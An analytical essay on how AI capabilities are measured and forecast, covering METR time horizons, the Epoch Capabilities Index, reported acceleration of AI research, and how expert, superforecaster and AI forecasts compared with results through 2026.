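Someone who extended the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have expected models to reach a 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2028. Models reached it by November 2026, so the forecast would have been off by almost a year and a half even though it correctly assumed exponential growth.

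Extending the faster rate with the same confidence is risky. Growth in reinforcement-learning compute has to slow, as an earlier section explained, so some of the extra speed may be temporary. The table's rows are also based on different sets of tasks and models. METR lacks the capacity to test every release, according to its method page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026), which is some reassurance about comparing versions. TH2 was a bigger change, though, because it added more open-ended work as well as longer tasks.

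### Running out of long tasks

METR needed longer tasks because the best models had begun to solve most of the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, an increase that would take models about 16 months at the 2025 rate of doubling.

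The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and evaluators can estimate it well only if the test has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The task set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

If two models stronger than GPT-5 had horizons of 12 and 24 hours and the same β as GPT-5's curve, they would solve 88% and 93% of one-hour tasks, a difference that a few badly specified tasks could hide. On 16-hour tasks the gap would be wider, 44% against 58%. But a success rate from 19 tasks, attempted once each, has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily fail to show which model was better.

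Human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

Adding more long tasks would narrow the interval, but Cotra doubts that the measure stays meaningful once tasks take weeks. Debugging a failing test is hard to divide between people because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project can usually be split into pieces, and work that takes a person years nearly always can. Cotra compares such projects to a 100-question school arithmetic test, which amounts to 100 separate tasks of 30 seconds each.

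If long projects were only collections of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might carry on indefinitely, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture would still count as long on that scale, but a large, easily divided software project would not.

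### Errors in the human times

Even below a working day, equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of t makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f, the same for all models:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task in the set is not much harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These curves also predicted results held out from the fit better than the logistic curves did.

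GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors crossed the flat stretch as their horizons grew to half an hour. A small gain in ability could have lengthened their horizons a lot, so the doublings of that period probably overstate progress. The flat stretch can't explain the fast doublings since early 2025, because the leading models had already passed it. Each later doubling should represent more progress than the earlier ones did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they didn't use release dates to fit their curves.

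A second reanalysis dealt with errors in the human times themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for the small number of timings per task, for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. In every variation the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
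- Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. People who give up would presumably have needed longer, so an average over successes alone makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon is too short by the same factor. Correcting the error raises the trend line without changing the doubling time, but it does change the forecast date for a 100-hour horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so that date comes about four months earlier at the recent pace and more than eight months earlier at the old one.

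An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test for one. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. Suppose models go from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour horizon in 20 months, which is four doublings of five months each. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the final horizon would be 32 hours at the slower group's speed. That would be five doublings, or one every four months.

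### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so no one benchmark has to last. Like the analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, it relies on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version, a model of ability C facing a benchmark of difficulty D scores

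score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

Here is a made-up case with two benchmarks, of difficulty 130 and 160, and a = 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
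| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

The harder benchmark separates the last two models, which score nearly the same on the easier one. The middle model has informative scores on both benchmarks, so its results can be used to place them on one scale. As long as new benchmarks overlap with old ones in this way, the index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate.

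Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch AI's index, unlike METR's scale, is not tied to human working time. This lets the index include almost any benchmark but makes its scores hard to interpret. Nobody can tell from the index alone what a model that gains 14 points will newly be able to do.

The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight Epoch AI published in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored a record 174, above the trend, according to the 11 November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and a five-point gain takes about four months at 14 points a year.

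GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched the new score, so the result was not limited to one developer. It is still weak evidence that the trend has become steeper. A record is the highest of several noisy estimates, so noise may have inflated it. High scores over a few weeks would also look the same whether models had jumped ahead once or had begun to improve faster.

The index and the time horizon should broadly agree. The LessWrong user dprkay notes in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A constant gain of 14 points a year should therefore correspond to a constant doubling time, but the doubling time shortened between 2024 and 2026. Perhaps a point on the index doesn't always represent the same proportional increase in horizon, or perhaps fitting a straight line to two years of scores hides a change in the rate of progress.

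### Judgment and everyday work

Both measures depend largely on tasks whose answers a program can check, which also suit reinforcement learning best. METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

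According to the same article, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, but it suggests improvement. There is no doubling time for such work, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in it to remain difficult to establish.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar gap, which Epoch AI found when it tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index.

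*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that METR horizons converted from Epoch index scores are far longer than horizons for real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

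Ratios at 80% success are sensitive to impossible tasks, though, and some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil. Naam lists this among the objections to the argument. Under METR's formula, if 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon of a model with GPT-5's β shrinks by a factor of 5.5, because the model has to succeed on 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. If 19% are impossible, the factor is about 40, as large as the gaps Naam reports. The 50% horizon would shrink by less than half in either case.

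The 33-fold gap could reflect much weaker ability on real work, or a moderate share of requests that the models have almost no chance of completing. Comparing results at a 50% success rate would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI acknowledges some gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on tasks from OpenAI employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

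### Has progress sped up?

In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far that AI development is accelerating, based on access to Anthropic's internal data. Its central estimate, as given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which also covers unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

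Readers can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to weigh it.

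The public graph can also be read in more than one way. dprkay refitted it and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, matched the points quite well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone. The choice between these readings matters a great deal to a forecaster. Suppose an index stood at 150 in October 2025, after rising 15 points a year, and reached 180 a year later.

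| Explanation | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The slope doubles to 30 points a year | 180 | 210 |
| One jump of 15 points, slope unchanged | 180 | 195 |
| A jump of 6 points, slope rises to 24 | 180 | 204 |

dprkay's own guess is that progress now runs at about twice the old rate but ran at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. The post also warns that the error bars are very wide, and that developers and benchmark designers respond to each other in ways that could make scores fall on straight lines.

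In the time-horizon data, by contrast, most of the speedup had happened by 2025. The doubling time had fallen by then from the original seven months to about 4.4, and it has since fallen to 3.6. The pace has therefore risen by only about a fifth since 2025, and the change of task set makes even that figure doubtful. However, these horizons cover public models, and Mowshowitz concedes that data from public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

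If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who had not seen the unredacted report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up about ten times.

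Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure. However, people may not be good judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure could be much too high or too low.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment.

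The two companies' accounts need not conflict, since Anthropic may be further along. A laboratory could also get a great deal of help from AI without seeing anything unusual in a year of scores. By Cotra's arithmetic, if AI doubled the speed of a laboratory's researchers, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only 20–30%. On an index that normally gains 14 points a year, that would add three or four points, less than the gap between Fable 5.2 and the record it broke.

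Google DeepMind's account has since shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, company executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

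## How forecasts of reasoning models have turned out

Many AI forecasts come from people, who weigh trends like these against whatever else they know. Enough of those forecasts have reached their target dates to compare them with results. A fair comparison allows for what each forecaster could have known at the time, since nobody had seen a reasoning model in 2022, but by 2026 everyone in the field had watched them improve for more than a year.

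### Before reasoning models

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks or contests, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

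| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advance in language models led to all four outcomes, so they were not independent. The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes were unrelated, and 2.3%, the chance of the least likely one, if they were perfectly linked. The right figure is somewhere between these, so the tournament is strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, though much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

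The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain their errors on AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

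### The o3 results and a survey for 2025

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with two results that few people had expected. The first was on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check. The previous best score was 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 within a month of the benchmark's release. The second was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The organisers of ARC-AGI reported that o3 scored 75.7% within their spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

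Epoch AI later tested o3 on FrontierMath itself and got 18.7% at best. Even that was a ninefold rise on the old record.

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Some answered before the o3 announcement and some after.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
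| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because it pooled an early group of answers that was far too low with a later group that was somewhat too high. Epoch AI puts the median of the early answers about 30 points below the result and the median of the later ones about 10 points above it. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3 had overtaken the early group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began.

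The AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A sample of the public would probably have forecast lower scores. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected them later.

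Their task was also easier than the one in 2022. They forecast one year ahead instead of three, on benchmarks with recent scores. Most of the gain came from developers scaling up an existing method, so a forecaster could do well by estimating what another year of scaling would achieve. The statistical forecasts described earlier, 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, were close to the survey medians and missed in the same directions, so human judgment seems to have added little to a fitted curve.

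The reasons some survey respondents gave help explain the misses. On Cybench, some did not extend the existing trend. Others wrongly expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores that would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that developers were optimising for the benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and is puzzled that the score did not reach 90%.

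About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Those ranges contained it 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench, fairly close to the intended 80%. The ranges for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the answer only 58% of the time. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, and it grew almost fivefold. The median respondent overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

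### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panelists still underestimated progress, although they had far more evidence about reasoning models than anyone had in 2022.

In a LEAP survey run between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

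The size of that miss is uncertain, however. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Other models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one.

A second LEAP survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the forecasts and METR's estimate.

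The experts seem to have expected growth that was too slow. Their median forecast had the horizon rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, in the roughly eight months that remained of 2026. That is one doubling every seven months, the average rate from 2019 to early 2025. At the 135-day doubling time of 2025, the horizon would have reached about 5.6 hours. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Together, the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take at least two and a half years, a much sharper slowdown than any in METR's data.

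Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on the LEAP panel, expected 6 hours by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he judges that forecast to be on track, but his others were less successful. On FrontierMath, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel. Models passed 32% in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

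Ajeya Cotra finished third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but her next forecast was too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by December, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. In March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

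By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, they had reached the top of Cotra's January range a month early but were still well below the March guess. METR had changed its task set in between, so neither comparison is exact. Cotra was right to raise the forecast in March, but may have raised it too much.

### The mathematics results of 2026

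Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematical research. In December 2024, when the first reasoning models were three months old, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

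A median so far in the future is uncertain to begin with. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), which reported an earlier round of the survey, found that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves, and both steps involve judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A different method might have moved the 2054 median by some years, but hardly as far as 2026.

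People with later information did only somewhat better. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew 17 forecasters, whose median answer was December 2035. The question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so they had to allow for time after the proof. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially help to. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

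*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports the most recent and most surprising figure. In the summer of 2026, at most a few months before the Navier–Stokes result, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Human mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about a 4% chance per year. Someone who started from that record and adjusted it slightly would forecast 5%, but the record is a good guide only while people are doing the work.

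Todd gives another reason for his error. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. If this explanation is right, even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have led him to the right answer, because he would still have underestimated what a high score meant for research.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt seems to have been right, but so many people make bold forecasts about AI that a single correct one is little evidence of skill.

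### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The best documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's dated numbers with what happened. Averaged over several kinds of measure, actual progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events set at the start of 2027 would happen at the end of that year, and those set at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

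The average covers very different results:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.
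- OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025. The scenario had put a valuation of that size in June.

The authors graded their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse guide. They later raised their main estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. That grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large SWE-bench miss, so part of the improvement may come from grading different predictions. It also includes some clear failures. Public concern about AI had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it, and China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project as the scenario described.

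*AI 2027* described one fast but plausible future, and the team that wrote it had later median dates. Eli Lifland, for instance, expected superhuman AI programmers in 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028. A scenario that runs a quarter or a third too fast is still much closer to what happened than a forecast with a median of 2054 for a result that came in 2026. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period but notes that it underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

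By November the same team had been surprised in the other direction. Using METR's report on Anthropic, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace all human researchers at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The new dates rest mainly on the METR report, and most of that report's best evidence is not public.

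Leaders of AI companies have also set dates that proved too early. Elon Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records all three as missed. The site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, one of them correct, and it picks prominent ones. It also records a forecast as missed whether it comes true six months late or never. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, so Amodei may turn out to have been more early than wrong.

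Todd judges the forecasts more favorably, saying that someone who expected what company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done well. That correction is small in calendar time, at most a year, but it can triple the wait, and tripling a five-year forecast would add a decade.

### Whether the questions are representative

The forecasts that people can grade are an unrepresentative sample of forecasts about AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that forecasting works best on clearly defined questions, which take a lot of work to write for a subject as vague as AI. Benchmarks provide such questions ready-made, but researchers build them from tasks that current models fail and a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these. A record made up mainly of benchmark forecasts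 will therefore contain more underestimates of progress than a record of forecasts about everything AI might change.

Results from other kinds of question support this. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by 2026. Among measures from outside the laboratory, the main exception is revenue, which has repeatedly grown faster than forecast.

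These results are also less independent than they seem. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise and fall together, probably because they draw on the same general ability. One good training method raises them all. The underestimates of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon may therefore have a single cause, that reinforcement learning kept working for longer than most people expected. If it had stalled in 2025, the same forecasters might have overestimated the result on every question.

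People can misread the answer to even a precise question. LEAP first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers criticized it, as described under the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 25%.

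### What the better forecasts did

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts and says he had corrected both by the end of 2025. One was about scale. He had thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, like one from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it equals one from 10% to 20%. Near the top of a benchmark the logarithm also misleads, because a score of 60% can't double. The logit avoids both problems:

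logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score rises by the same amount whenever the odds of success grow by the same factor. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, which means the odds grew about 34-fold. A forecaster who extended that rise by nine months would have predicted 70% using percentage points, or 91% using a constant rate on the logit scale. The actual score was 94%.

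That is only one benchmark, chosen with hindsight, and the same method would have failed on SWE-bench Verified. There, o3 raised the score from 55% to 71.7% in one step, which doubled the odds of solving a task. Over the next year the odds rose by only two thirds, while the median forecast of 88% required them to almost triple. A logit scale helps forecasters extend a trend sensibly, but it doesn't show whether a recent gain is part of a trend or a single jump.

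The other mistake was giving too little weight to a change in trend. Epoch AI's data showed faster progress from 2024 onwards, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but progress continued at the new rate. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, and the LEAP experts seem to have stayed with the old rate.

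Forecasters should not always believe the latest data. ryan_greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lengthened his timelines in 2025 because he had thought unusually fast progress quite likely and GPT-5 did not show it. He shortened them again in 2026 after two models, and then their successors, performed well above his expectations, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He treated the first surprise as weak evidence, since some models will always be better than expected, and gave more weight to the second.

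When two trends are both plausible, a single forecast halfway between them may match neither. In the LEAP question, extrapolating from the old doubling time gave about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the newer one gave 5.6. A forecaster who thought them equally likely could have given a range that covered both. That range would have been less precise than a single forecast of 3.4 hours, but it would have allowed for more growth in the rest of the year after the Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours in May.

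### Language models as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, and on ordinary questions they have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

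The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that models which keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. Still, a live contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

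Forecasters' skill on ordinary questions has not carried over to questions about AI. Alexander writes that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year.

Models can err in the opposite direction when forecasting other fast-growing quantities. Merrill, Lee and Karger reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026) that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts when growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop. They gave models rows of numbers from the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics and asked for five points of a probability distribution for later case counts. Infections later fell because of a public-health measure. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general ability and forecast quality was −0.62, so stronger models tended to do worse. When they replaced the exponential growth with a straight line and kept the crash, the correlation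 was +0.61.

The stronger models recognised the exponential growth more accurately and extended it further. Their low estimates barely changed, but their 90th percentile, the value they gave a 10% chance of being exceeded, rose with the trend and ended far above the outcome. The same happened with real data on COVID-19, American house prices before 2006, hyperinflation and measles. Stronger models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). This reversal did not occur with influenza, whose outbreaks grow less explosively.

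Many forecasting tests would miss this because they use yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two models both give a 30% chance of more than 500 cases, but one has its 90th percentile at 1,000 cases and the other at 100,000. If there are 200 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.09. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile above the outcome is a tenth of the difference, which is 80 for the first model and 9,980 for the second. On questions drawn from a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that stronger models did better on the Brier score but did worse at long range on a score that covers the whole distribution.

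Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors, because models identified the hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly, and naming the subject did not improve those forecasts. When forecasting 1980s prices in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it then followed the trend to a median about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, however, giving the country and start date made stronger models better forecasters again.

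The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had stopped in each case, so those results don't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data are better evidence of that because they cover every season from 1928 to 1962. All the models tested scored 155 or less on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the current record is 174, and newer models may behave differently.

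METR's time horizon is a similar series. It has grown exponentially for seven years, but the growth in reinforcement-learning compute that contributed to this trend has to slow. A model that confidently extrapolates the trend would correct the error that most human forecasters have made so far, but it would be badly wrong if the time horizon's growth slowed.

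## How to test and decide when a prediction may be wrong

A developer who doesn't know whether a trend will hold must still decide whether to train, use or release the next model. Careful tests can reduce the uncertainty, and some decision rules work even when the forecast is poor.

### Measuring a curve instead of a score

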